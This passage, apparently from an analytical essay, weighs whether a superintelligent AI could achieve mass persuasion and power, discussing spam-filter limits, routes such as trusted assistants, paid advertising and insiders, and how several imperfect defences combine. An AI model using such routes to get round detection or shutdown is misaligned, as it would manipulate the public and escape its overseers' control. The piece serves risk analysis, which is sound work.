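The view that intelligence is overrated does little to weaken Karnofsky's argument that AI is dangerous. His argument relies on numbers, money and coordination, which Patel and AI Impacts say matter more than individual brilliance.

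### What the spam-filter argument can establish

Intelligence and an internet connection are not enough for mass persuasion, as the argument about spam filters shows. In the invented campaign at the start, even a perfect persuader won 95% fewer converts when its accounts lasted one day instead of 20, although it was equally persuasive in both cases. A more intelligent AI might make its accounts last longer, but that depends on how providers find accounts, what AI they use and what a new account costs, none of which follows from the attacker's intelligence.

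The argument doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail, because that would require showing that every route is closed, including assistants people already trust, paid advertising, a few well-placed insiders and methods nobody has thought of. Even if each defence is good, the overall protection can be poor. If an AI had ten routes and the defence on each independently held 90% of the time, all ten would hold only about 35% of the time.

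Real routes are not independent, which could help either side. An AI that can defeat one defence may be able to defeat the others in the same way. But a failed attempt can alert people, who may then restrict the AI's access or shut it down before it tries the next route.

The essay's broader thesis is less convincing than its point about spam. AI has learned to persuade without a human brain, and its results in mathematics show that intelligence is useful for much more than contests. The weak form of the opposing claim remains plausible when the gap in intelligence is very large, though the best evidence for it is a single species, humans, that took a very long time to become powerful. For an AI moderately smarter than people, the access, money and trust people give it probably matter more than the extra intelligence.
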